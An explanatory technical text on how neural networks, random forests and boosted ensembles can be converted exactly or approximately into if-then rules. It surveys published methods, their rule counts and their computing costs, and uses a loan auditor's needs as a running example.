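Adding layers to a neural network can multiply the number of regions that rules must describe, while adding units to a single layer only adds regions. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its first layer computes 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 0.5). The result rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half, so x and 1 − x give the same result. A second, identical layer folds the result again. After ten layers, with only 20 units in total, the output zigzags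 in 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer would give at most 21. If the model approves whenever the final output is above 0.5, the approved inputs form 512 separate intervals. Stating the approvals takes 512 rules, because a rule made of threshold conditions on one input can cover only one interval.

Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the same thing can happen with more inputs, as *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) describes. For two inputs and layers of ten units, each additional layer can multiply the number of regions by 25. A network with one layer can have 56 regions, one with two layers at least 1,400, and one with three at least 35,000. These figures are for the most complicated network of each shape. A trained network may have far fewer regions, although counting them exactly is computationally hard.

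### Programs that write out the rules

Several research groups have written software to do the conversion. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents EC-DT, which builds a tree with one level for each hidden unit and then discards any rule whose conditions contradict each other. Most of the test networks had two hidden layers of five units each, which allows at most 1,024 activation patterns. After pruning, the networks needed an average of about 13 rules for an artificial problem with two inputs, 29 for recognizing human skin from the colour of an image patch, and 110 for a set of particle-physics data. Two networks that steered a simulated sheepdog needed 232 and 282. The rules agreed with the network on every test case.

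Conversion time rose steeply with the size of the network. On the physics data, a network with 10 hidden units took 1.9 seconds, one with 20 took 34 minutes, and one with 30 took 24 days. Each additional ten units multiplied the time by about a thousand, so at that rate a network with 40 would take more than 60 years.

The rule behind a single refused application is much easier to state. Running the network on that application shows which units are on, and only that pattern matters. Nguyen and colleagues' program wrote out such a rule in 0.0035 seconds on average.

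*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts neural networks into rules. It handles networks whose inputs are all categories, so the rules can use plain conditions such as "colour is red" instead of weighted sums. In the paper's introductory example, a network with 15 weights and constants predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Since every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, the first hidden unit simplifies to max(0, 3 × red + medium + big − 3), where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Its output is above zero only for a red tomato that is medium or big. Similar steps for the second unit and the output reduce the whole network to "ripe if red and not small".

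The rule lists for networks trained on real data did not shrink as well. Lal and Mithal trained networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, on four public data sets, and listed only the rules for the positive answer. They also tried a shorter list containing only the rules satisfied by at least one training case.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Its fidelity where the network errs |
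|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

It took 12,802 rules to state a neural network with nine hidden units that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The list is this long partly because the method takes the inputs in a fixed order. A rule that mentions the fifth input must also assign values to the first four, so one broad rule becomes many narrow ones.

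The last column shows the risk of trimming the rules. For nursery admission, dropping 38 of the 280 rules lowers overall fidelity only slightly, but the shortened list matches the network's output on only about half of the test cases that the network gets wrong. A list limited to the rules that the training data happened to use is therefore a poor guide to why a network makes mistakes.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid impossible branches by checking, before splitting a node, that some input could reach each side. They converted networks that control two standard simulations, a car that must climb out of a valley and a cart that balances a pole. The networks included one with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and every conversion took less than a minute. Those 64 units have about 10^19 conceivable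 patterns, but the car's controller has only two inputs, position and speed, which keeps the number of real regions small.

Chang and colleagues prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if everything else stays fixed. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, which is 8 for the cart, with four inputs and two hidden layers, and would be 40 for the mortgage network. They also used the trees for automated checking rather than for people to read. For the car, software could check up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network that the controller reaches its goal. For the cart, the check was up to twice as fast.

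Later work has made conversion feasible for larger networks by leaving the tree incomplete. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) describe a program, RENTT, that builds only the branches that training records reach. In their tests on three small data sets, EC-DT's running time grew with roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. They extrapolate that RENTT would convert a network of 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

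The saving arises because each training record ends at one leaf, so the tree cannot have more leaves than there are records, whatever the size of the network. Every branch in the tree is exact. But an applicant who produces a pattern that no training record produced has no branch, so the program must add one. An auditor who searches the tree for rare treatment of unusual applicants may miss it because RENTT has not built the relevant branches.

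### Shorter statements with named units

As with parity, naming intermediate results shortens the folding example. Ten definitions can replace the 512 rules, with each definition giving the result of one fold in terms of the previous fold's result. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, apply this idea to ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and an output clipped to the same range.

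Preto and Finger write the network in Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, and "or" adds two values and caps the sum at 1. Formulas alone can handle only whole-number weights in this logic, so Preto and Finger add side conditions. To express a third of x, for example, they introduce a name Z and require that Z + Z + Z equal x, with Z no greater than one third. Large weights need few extra names, because repeated doubling gives 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies of a quantity, and 25 copies can be written as 16 + 8 + 1.

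Two earlier approaches, listing the regions first and substituting each neuron's formula into the next, could produce exponentially long formulas. Preto and Finger instead give each neuron's output its own name and write formulas that link the names, so the total length grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The reduction in length is large, but the benefit to readers is much smaller. A list with one definition per neuron is nearly the network itself in another notation, and a reader who wants to know the effect of income must still trace it through every definition. Preto and Finger accept that large formulas are not necessarily readable and see formal verification as the more immediate use.

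### Why a complete list can fail to explain

Researchers disagree about whether exact conversion makes a neural network understandable. Villani and McBurney call the equivalent tree a white-box model and say that computing it lets people fully understand the network's overall behaviour. Monke and colleagues also produce exact trees but warn that these may be too complex to understand. They use theirs mainly to calculate how much each input matters.

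The size of a single rule supports the second view. In the mortgage network, a rule has a condition for each of the 200 hidden units and one for the output. Each condition has 20 weights and a constant, so one rule contains 4,221 numbers. Three such rules contain more numbers than the entire network.

Even small rules of this kind are hard to read, because every condition mixes all the inputs. For the skin problem, Nguyen and colleagues compare a rule from an ordinary fitted tree with one from EC-DT. The ordinary rule classifies a patch as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The EC-DT rule has 11 conditions. The first is −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23, and the other ten look much the same. To make the rule easier to read, they fix red at its maximum and plot the region the rule covers against blue and green. This works well for three inputs,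 but nobody can draw such a plot for twenty.

With mixed conditions, an auditor also learns little from asking the simplest question, whether a rule uses the postal district. In an exact conversion, the district has some weight in nearly every condition of every rule, so the answer is always yes. The auditor needs to know whether changing the district can change the decision from approval to refusal or the reverse, and cannot tell this just by reading the rules.

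The rules also depend on one another, because they are built from the same weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes a type of network that is exactly equivalent to a tree with weighted-sum conditions. M neurons in such a network can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because all the branches share the same weights. In one example, a second neuron receives both the inputs and the output of the first. When the first neuron is off, the second tests whether −4 × x1 + x2 + 4 is at least zero. When the first is on, the second uses the same weights but tests whether −3 × x2 + 8 is at least zero. These conditions look unrelated when written as rules, so a reader of a long list of them could not easily see that they combine the same few weights in different ways.

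Networks that process photographs or text are also hard to state as rules because their individual inputs mean nothing on their own. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and shifting it by one pixel can change most of them without changing what the image shows. A rule about pixel 40,311 would be useless to a reader even if it were short and had no exceptions. Any readable rule for such a network has to refer to something the network computes between its input and its output.

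### M-of-N rules from clustered weights

Methods that build rules from a network's internal parts predate the ReLU. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method in their review to 1988 and find that most methods since then suit only shallow networks. Many are decompositional, meaning they chain together rules for single neurons.

The best-known early method comes from Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). They worked with networks that start out as an expert's rules. A program translates the rules into units and weights, training adjusts the weights, and the extraction method then reads off the revised rules. Earlier programs had searched for every combination of inputs that could turn a unit on, and the number of combinations explodes as inputs are added. Towell and Shavlik relied instead on the observation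 that many of a unit's weights are nearly equal, so that it matters how many of the corresponding inputs are present and hardly matters which. Their method has six steps:

1. For each unit, sort the incoming weights into groups of similar size.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the constants, to repair damage from the averaging.
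5. Write each unit as one rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to an M-of-N condition.

Suppose a unit in the bank's network responds to signs of payment trouble. Its weights are 4.1 for a missed payment, 4.0 for a returned cheque, 3.9 for a court judgment, 0.3 for a recent move and 0.2 for a new job. The unit is on when the weights of the inputs that are present add up to more than 7. The first three weights form a group with an average of 4, and the last two form a group with an average of 0.25. Using these averages, any two large weights add up to 8, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one large weight plus both small ones adds up to only 4.5. The small group therefore makes no difference, and the rule is "on if at least two of missed payment, returned cheque and court judgment are present".

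Here the rule matches the original unit exactly, but averaging can also change decisions. If the three large weights were 5, 4 and 3 and the threshold were 7.5, the second and third signs together would give 7 and leave the unit off. Averaging would make each weight 4, so any two signs would give 8 and turn it on. The retraining in step 4 can adjust the threshold but keeps the three weights equal. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) says that all the early extraction methods leave this kind of gap between the rules and the network, and proposes training networks whose neurons correspond exactly to logical formulas. The criticism is fair for clustered weights, but exact conversion of a ReLU network leaves no such gap.

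Two features made the rules in Towell and Shavlik's networks readable, and most current networks lack both. First, training had pushed their sigmoid units close to 0 or 1, so each unit was effectively either on or off. A ReLU that is on can output 0.01 or 50, and the next layer reacts differently to each. Lal and Mithal point out that they had to develop a new method because existing decompositional methods all assumed nearly binary units. Second, the units in Towell and Shavlik's networks took their meanings from the expert's rules, so a unit already stood for something like "payment trouble" before training began. In a network that starts from random weights, somebody has to work out what each unit stands for.

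*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts rules from image networks. It works with kernels, the small filters that an image network slides across a picture. It records which kernels respond to each training image in a table of ones and zeros, and a rule learner then finds rules with exceptions that reproduce the classes. A typical rule classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink. The rule is easy to read, but "bed" is a label for a kernel, and the rule is only as good as that label. Turning each response into a one or a zero also loses information, so the rules only approximate the network. They also cover only the last stage of the decision and don't explain how the network recognizes a bed.

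### Rules about attention in a language model

Language models are the hardest networks to state as rules. Nearly all are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, which add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

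*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers first use sparse autoencoders to split each head's inputs and outputs into features. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at passages that activate it strongly and guessing what those passages have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead use the head's weights to calculate which pairs of input features turn on an output feature. For each pair, one score measures how strongly the head attends from the current token to an earlier one, and another measures whether the earlier token raises or lowers the output feature.

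This produces three types of rule. A skip-gram rule turns a feature on when one token appears somewhere before another, as with "If" followed later by "then". An absence rule blocks a feature when a certain token is present. For example, one feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" suppresses it. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that tends to respond more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

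Absence rules arise because the attention shares must add up to one. Each share is proportional to e raised to the token's score. When "If" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "If" receives 88 percent of the attention. Adding a distracting token with a score of 3 lowers the share for "If" to 26 percent, and adding a second copy lowers it to 15 percent. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of real passages. The feature weakened as they added more copies.

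To find the rules for a feature, the researchers select 10,000 promising pairs from the weights, rank them and keep the best. They then test whether the rules predict when the feature is active. For most features, around 100 skip-gram rules give a good description. Features in later layers need more rules and still fit worse. Absence rules, which describe what blocks a feature, are common even in the first layer. The paper's abstract says they affect over a quarter of first-layer features, but its introduction says over a third. Someone who only reads passages that activate a feature would tend to miss these rules, because those passages reveal little about what blocks it.

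The test is fairly easy because, for each feature, it compares the 100 passages with the strongest activation to 100 passages where the feature is completely inactive, leaving out the weak and doubtful cases in between. The rules also predict only whether a feature is on, even though the strength of its activation can matter to later layers.

The number of rules is also discouraging. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, those 14,400 features alone would need 1.44 million rules. The conditions correspond directly to tokens only in the first layer. In later layers they refer to other features, which need their own descriptions, and the rules don't cover the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. The rules are readable, but each describes a small part of a small model, and nobody has yet chained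 them into a rule for what the model will write.

Writing rules is easier for a single piece of text, just as it is for a single loan application. Friedman and colleagues describe concurrent work by Harish Kamath and others (2025) that traces which pairs of features direct attention in one prompt, for example when the model names an antonym or checks whether an answer is correct. Kamath's approach and Friedman's both depend on the features that the autoencoder supplies. Tripathy and Buckmann's search of Gemma-3 found no single feature for race, and without one neither approach could produce a rule that mentions race.

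## Turning a tree ensemble into one tree or a short rule list

A random forest consists entirely of if-then rules with plain threshold conditions, so it has none of the weighted sums that make a converted neural network hard to read. It is opaque because its output depends on a vote among paths, one from each tree, instead of on a single path as in one decision tree. A boosted ensemble also combines a path from every tree, but it does so by adding their scores.

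Three trees with one test each are enough to show the effect:

- Tree A approves if income is above 30,000.
- Tree B approves if income is above 40,000.
- Tree C approves if debt is below 10,000.

Suppose an applicant earns 35,000. Tree A approves and tree B refuses, so tree C decides. The forest therefore approves people with little debt if they earn more than 30,000, and everyone else only if they earn more than 40,000. No single tree contains this rule, because none tests both income and debt. An auditor who has read all three trees still has to combine them to find the rule, and a real forest may have 500 trees.

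### The cells of a forest

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes an ensemble exactly by dividing the input space at every threshold used in any of its trees. It calls the resulting boxes cells. In the example, two thresholds split income into three ranges and one threshold splits debt into two, which makes six cells. Two applicants in the same cell get the same result on every test, so every tree gives them the same prediction, and so does the forest.

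If there are p inputs and input j has h_j different thresholds, the number of cells is

(h_1 + 1) × (h_2 + 1) × ... × (h_p + 1)

Five thresholds on each of ten inputs divide the input space into 6^10, or about 60 million, cells. Even a small forest can produce that many, because ten trees of depth 3 can contain up to 70 tests and this example needs only 50.

A list with one rule per cell reproduces the forest exactly, but a shorter version usually exists because one rule can often cover several neighbouring cells with the same output. The six cells in the example reduce to a tree with four leaves, which first tests whether debt is below 10,000 and then compares income with either 30,000 or 40,000.

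### How large an equivalent tree can get

Stacking the trees, as in the proof by Bressan and colleagues, turns any tree ensemble into one equivalent tree. It replaces every leaf of one tree with a copy of the next, so each leaf of the combined tree determines every original tree's vote or score, and therefore the ensemble's output.

A path through the combined tree passes through each original tree once, so the combined tree's depth is at most the sum of their depths. For ten trees of depth 3, the limit is 30, but the numbers of leaves multiply. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) uses the same construction and gives an upper bound of m^ℓ on the size of the result for ℓ trees with at most m leaves each. For ten trees with eight leaves each, that is about 1.07 billion.

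Vidal and colleagues show that for some ensembles, any equivalent single tree must be as deep as the depths of all the ensemble's trees added together. Suppose nine trees each approve an applicant who passes one test, with a different test in each tree, and eight more trees refuse everyone. Approval takes nine of the 17 votes, so the applicant must pass all nine tests. An equivalent tree must check all nine before approving anyone, so its depth is at least nine, the sum of the depths. But a chain of the nine tests is enough and has only ten leaves, so this example does not show that an equivalent tree must be large.

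Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, prove that a single tree equivalent to a forest must sometimes be much larger. Nine trees are enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose there are nine inputs, each a whole number from 1 to 8. Each tree tests a different input and votes "yes" if the number is even, which takes seven thresholds, eight leaves and a depth of 3. The forest has only 72 leaves. Now take any single tree that always gives the same output as the forest.

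1. Consider only the inputs that produce a five-to-four vote. There are 126 ways to choose which five trees are in the majority, two possible outcomes, and four possible values for each number once its vote is known. That makes 126 × 2 × 4^9, or about 66 million close votes.
2. Pick a "yes" leaf of the single tree and a close vote that ends there. Five of its numbers are even. Raising or lowering one of them by one would make it odd and change the outcome to "no", so the leaf cannot contain the changed input. A leaf covers an unbroken range of each input, so it can contain no other value of that number.
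3. All close votes in the leaf therefore share the same five even numbers. The other four numbers must be odd, with four possible values each, so the leaf contains at most 4^4 = 256 close votes. "No" leaves work the same way, with odd and even exchanged.

Dividing the total by 256 shows that the single tree needs at least 258,048 leaves. For ℓ trees with s tests each, where both numbers are odd, Komusiewicz and colleagues give the general lower limit on leaves as

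(s + 1)^ℓ / (ℓ × ((s + 1)/2)^((ℓ − 1)/2))

This formula counts the close votes more roughly and gives about 58,000 leaves for the example. By either count, the number of leaves needed grows exponentially with the number of trees. If each of 21 trees has a single yes-or-no test, the exact count is 705,432 leaves, the same as for a majority vote of 21 answers.

### Born-again trees

A forest that counts even numbers is unlikely to occur in practice. Vidal and colleagues measured how large an equivalent tree has to be for forests trained on real data. They took the term "born-again tree" from Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, who in 1996 used an ensemble to generate data and then fitted a new tree to that data. Breiman and Shang's tree only approximated the ensemble, whereas Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest tree that gives the same output as the ensemble for every possible input.

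Finding the smallest single tree equivalent to a forest is NP-hard. The proof translates a logical formula with k clauses into a forest. Each clause gets a tree that votes "true" when the clause holds, and another k − 1 trees always vote "false", so "true" wins the majority only if every clause holds. If no assignment of values satisfies every clause, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf marked "false". Finding the smallest tree would therefore show whether the formula has a solution. Even checking that a proposed tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

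Their algorithm works with boxes made of neighbouring cells. A box whose cells all have the same output needs a tree of depth 0. For any other box, the algorithm tries each threshold that cuts it in two, finds the depth each part needs, and adds one to the larger depth. The threshold with the lowest result is the best first test. The algorithm stores the result for each box because the same box can come up many times.

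In the three-tree example, cutting at an income of 30,000 leaves a lower part where every case is refused and an upper part that needs two more tests, for a depth of 3. Cutting at a debt of 10,000 leaves two parts that need one test each, for a depth of 2, so the algorithm puts the debt test first.

An exhaustive search would be far too slow, because the example with 60 million cells has about 17 trillion boxes. But a box inside another box never needs a deeper tree. As a threshold moves upward, the depth needed for the lower part never falls and the depth needed for the upper part never rises, so the algorithm can find the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range. This works only for minimizing depth. The number of leaves is the sum of the counts for the two parts, so to minimize it the algorithm has to try the thresholds one by one. In the experiments, finding the shallowest tree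 took 7 seconds on average, and finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 234.

Vidal and colleagues used six data sets, on breast cancer, reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (FICO), pulsars (HTRU2), diabetes and wheat seeds. They first grouped continuous inputs into ten levels. For each data set, they trained ten forests on different subsets of the records, each with ten trees of depth at most 3. The table gives the average number of leaves.

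| Data set | Forest | Equivalent tree with fewest leaves | Same tree without empty branches | Shallowest equivalent tree | Same tree without empty branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
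| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 | 450.9 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 | 16.3 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The exact trees are much smaller than the worst case of a billion leaves. For three of the data sets, the smallest equivalent tree has fewer leaves than the forest and predicts without a vote. But sizes vary widely around the averages. Among the ten FICO forests, the smallest equivalent tree had from 4 to 107 leaves, although the forests came from overlapping sets of records.

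The shallowest trees averaged 567 leaves partly because the algorithm was minimizing only depth. When it looked for the fewest leaves among the shallowest trees, the average fell to 266 at the same average depth of 9.3. Saying that a forest "needs 567 leaves" would therefore overstate its opacity, even before pruning.

### Leaves that no record reaches

Most leaves in these exact trees cover inputs that do not occur in the training data. Vidal and colleagues worked through each tree from the bottom up, and wherever a test had no training records on one side, they replaced it with the branch on the other side. This cut the shallowest trees from 567 leaves to 33 and the trees with the fewest leaves from 227 to 16. The procedure keeps every leaf that contains a training record, so on average only 16 of the 227 leaves contained any.

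So many leaves are empty because the forest can create far more cells than there are patients. An average breast cancer forest has about 51 tests on nine inputs, which can produce as many as 25 million cells. The data set has 683 patients, who can occupy at most 683 of them. In the empty cells, the output depends on how trees fitted to patients in other cells happen to combine. An exact tree has to reproduce all of these outputs, even for impossible combinations of inputs, such as a pregnant man.

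On these data sets, most of the complexity lies in regions with no data. Removing it hardly affected accuracy on new records, which averaged 0.804 for the forests and 0.803 for the shallowest trees after pruning.

Two models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs. The pruned tree agrees with the forest on all training records, because each record still ends at the same leaf, but it may disagree on new ones. For breast cancer, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the two must have disagreed on at least 0.7 percent of new patients. The rate may be higher, because patients that only the tree classifies correctly offset patients that only the forest classifies correctly.

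An empty branch can also describe people who could exist, such as a 70-year-old first-time buyer. The pruned tree would treat this person like a neighbour in the data, even if the forest would treat them differently. RENTT's incomplete trees for neural networks have the same problem. An auditor concerned about a particular group can instead run the exact algorithm on a box that contains only that group, such as applicants from the listed postal districts. The resulting tree is never deeper than the one for all applicants.

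The experiments also used very small forests, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version for larger problems. It chooses each test from a random sample of 1,000 cells and uses an integer-programming solver to prove that a box has only one output before making it a leaf. Its trees are still exact, but they had about 20 percent more leaves than the smallest possible ones. This version took less than a minute on a data set with 130,000 records and 50 inputs.

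### Removing trees and changing the tests

Some of the trees in a forest are redundant. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) remove trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest so that the output stays the same for every possible input. Their program, FIPE, first finds a small weighted selection of trees that matches the full ensemble on a limited set of inputs. It then searches the whole input space for an input on which the two differ. It adds any such input to the set and repeats both steps until none exists, at which point the selection is exact.

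Boosted ensembles of 50 trees shrank to between 9 and 35 trees, depending on the data set, with 16 left for FICO and 13 for COMPAS. Finding the smallest selection is NP-hard, but a faster version that minimizes the total weight of the trees almost always did equally well. On one set of radar data, both versions left 27 trees, and the faster one took about 2 minutes instead of 75. The result is still an ensemble, so a reader must still combine the remaining trees.

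Another approach replaces the forest with a few typical trees. The most representative tree (MRT) is the one with the smallest average distance to the others. One distance measure compares which inputs the trees test, giving a test at the root full weight, a test one level down half weight, and so on. An artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree built from the forest's tests to be as close as possible to the whole forest.

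Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, divided forests of 500 trees into as many as ten groups and represented each group with one tree. Using more representatives generally matched the forest more closely. On real data, trees chosen from the forest tended to match it better than artificial ones, though the artificial trees had fewer leaves. But ten representatives are still an ensemble, as large as the ones that Vidal and colleagues had to convert.

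The form of a forest's conditions also adds to its size. Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, trained single trees to predict numbers using weighted-sum conditions. They adjusted all the conditions together instead of choosing them one at a time. On 16 data sets, these trees had 2.03 percent better test accuracy on average than random forests. This suggests that forests often use many threshold conditions to build slanted boundaries that a few weighted sums could describe. Such a tree has fewer rules, but each condition is harder to read. It is also a separate model, so it does not show an auditor what an existing forest does.

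### Choosing a short list from thousands of paths

A set of rules short enough to fit on a page usually can't reproduce an ensemble exactly. *PACE* (2026), a paper on shrinking ensembles, points out that an exact tree may remain very large in practice, while a tree fitted to the ensemble's outputs is not guaranteed to match them. Rule extraction instead starts from the root-to-leaf paths in the ensemble's trees, each of which is a readable rule. A forest of 500 trees with eight leaves each has 4,000 such paths, so a method has to decide which rules to keep and how to get one output from them.

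**inTrees**, published by Houtao Deng in 2019, takes the forest's paths and removes conditions that make little difference. It then builds an ordered list by repeatedly picking the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favor of rules that cover more records and have fewer conditions. After each pick, it sets aside the records the rule covers and re-evaluates the remaining rules on the rest. The list ends with a default rule. Because inTrees measures error against the true outcomes, it does not directly optimize fidelity to the forest.

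**RuleFit**, by Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu (2008), treats each path through a tree as a rule and turns it into a variable that is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. It then fits a weighted sum of these variables and the original inputs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The rules and inputs with nonzero weights form the model.

**SIRUS**, by Clément Bénard and colleagues (2021), grows a forest and keeps the rules that occur most often in its trees. Two trees rarely split at exactly the same threshold, so SIRUS allows only a few fixed thresholds per input, such as the values that divide the records into tenths. The same rule then appears in many trees. Each rule SIRUS keeps gives one value if its conditions hold and another if they don't, and the model combines these values.

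**Node harvest**, by Nicolai Meinshausen (2010), gives each rule a weight of zero or more. For every training record, the weights of the rules that apply must add up to one. The method picks the weights that minimize the squared error under these constraints, and most of them are zero. The output for a new case is the weighted average of the predictions of the rules that apply to it.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) selects rules with integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem made up of yes-or-no choices. Each choice is whether to keep a path from the forest as a rule, and every training record must satisfy exactly one of the chosen rules. The method favors rules with small errors and rules whose thresholds are common in the forest. A new case may still match several rules or none. If it matches several,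 the method uses the one that covers the most training records, and if it matches none, the method uses a default.

Because RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest combine the outputs of several rules, they shorten the forest but keep a small version of the vote. inTrees and the integer program let one rule decide each case. Bonasera and Carrizosa show the difference with a data set on which their method produces four rules that all test the same input:

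- If input 122 is at most 47.25, predict 2.12.
- If it is above 47.25 and at most 59.20, predict 0.84.
- If it is above 59.20 and at most 67.20, predict −0.13.
- If it is above 67.20, predict −0.80.

When this input is 50, a reader only has to find the second line. SIRUS produces only three rules for the same data, but the reader must evaluate all three, multiply their outputs by 0.57, 0.44 and 0.27, and add the products. The sum is 0.97 or 0.51, depending on another input, before adding any constant.

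Bonasera and Carrizosa also measured how closely the four methods imitate a forest of 500 trees. They used trees of depth 2 and at most four rules for 14 yes-or-no problems, and trees of depth 3 and at most 15 rules for 22 problems with numerical outcomes. They scaled the numerical outcomes to a variance of 1, so a squared difference of 0.05 is 5 percent of the variance.

| Method | Rules, yes-or-no problems | Fidelity | Rules, numerical problems | Mean squared difference from forest |
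|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 4.0 | 89.3% | 8.4 | 0.047 |
| RuleFit | 3.2 | 90.3% | 10.2 | 0.047 |
| SIRUS | 3.6 | 94.6% | 11.5 | 0.092 |
| Node harvest | 2.5 | 82.1% | 8.0 | 0.065 |

Fewer than four SIRUS rules gave the same answer as 500 trees in almost 95 percent of cases. But the forests were simple, and high agreement is easier to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. In the bank-marketing data, about 88 percent of customers declined the offer, so a rule that always predicts "no" would agree with most sensible models nearly that often. SIRUS also fell from first place to last when the outputs were numbers rather than categories.

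### Twelve methods compared

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, applying 12 methods to forests of 500 trees. It used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 real data sets, 39 with categories as outputs and 28 with numbers. Six of the methods were inTrees, RuleFit, SIRUS, node harvest and both kinds of representative tree. The other six were surrogates fitted to the forest's outputs, five trees and one linear model. In this comparison, RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest also grew new trees to predict the forest's outputs and took rules from those trees. Only inTrees and the representative trees used the paths or tests of the original forest.

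To make the methods comparable, Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required each leaf to contain at least 10 percent of the training records, which limits a tree to ten leaves and nine tests. They set a similar limit on the number of conditions in inTrees and RuleFit, and restricted SIRUS to ten rules with at most two conditions each. They could not limit the size of the most representative tree, because it is taken unchanged from the forest, and node harvest's overlapping rules could also exceed the limit.

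No method was best at everything. These are the winners on the real data sets:

| Aim | Categories as outputs | Numbers as outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's outputs | inTrees, then CTree | SLIM |
| Use the same inputs as the forest | Most representative tree, then inTrees | Most representative tree, then SIRUS |
| Have the fewest conditions | Artificial representative tree and CTree | Artificial representative tree |
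| Predict the true outcome | inTrees | SLIM |

CTree is a tree that chooses its splits with statistical tests. SLIM is a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, and it approximated the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outputs. Its small number of splits understates its complexity, because Mairhöfer and colleagues did not count the formulas. With 20 inputs and ten leaves, the formulas can contain up to 210 numbers in total. Someone who needs rules with only threshold conditions would have to choose a lower-ranked method.

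inTrees matched the forest's categories best, which is more surprising because it fits its rules to the true outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues suggest that its compact rules capture combinations of inputs well. Consistent with this, inTrees did well in one of their simulations, where the output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is "yes", so neither input is informative without the other. It did badly at recognizing ten different digits, probably because a budget of about nine conditions leaves hardly one condition per digit.

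The sizes varied widely even with the common limit. In simulations with categorical outputs, artificial representative trees had two to five conditions; inTrees, RuleFit and CTree had five to nine; and the most representative trees had 25 to 76. With numerical outputs, artificial representative trees had three or four conditions, SIRUS had about 15, node harvest up to 103 and the most representative tree up to 671. A tree that is typical of its forest can therefore be far too large to read. It can also imitate the forest poorly. With numerical outputs, the most representative tree was the closest to the forest in its choice of inputs but not in its predictions. A model can also be the closest in its predictions but not in its choice of inputs.

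Two of the four researchers who produced the rankings, Björn-Hergen Laabs and Silke Szymczak, helped develop the artificial representative tree, though they openly report both its small size and its weak fidelity. The available software for several methods could handle only numerical outputs, and node harvest produced results for just 13 of the 28 data sets with such outputs. The ranks are also only relative, so even the best imitation of a complicated forest may be wrong too often to be useful.

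The size limit matters more to the bank's auditor than the ranking does. If every leaf must contain at least a tenth of the records, the tree cannot have a separate leaf for the one in thirty applicants whose results change because of their address.

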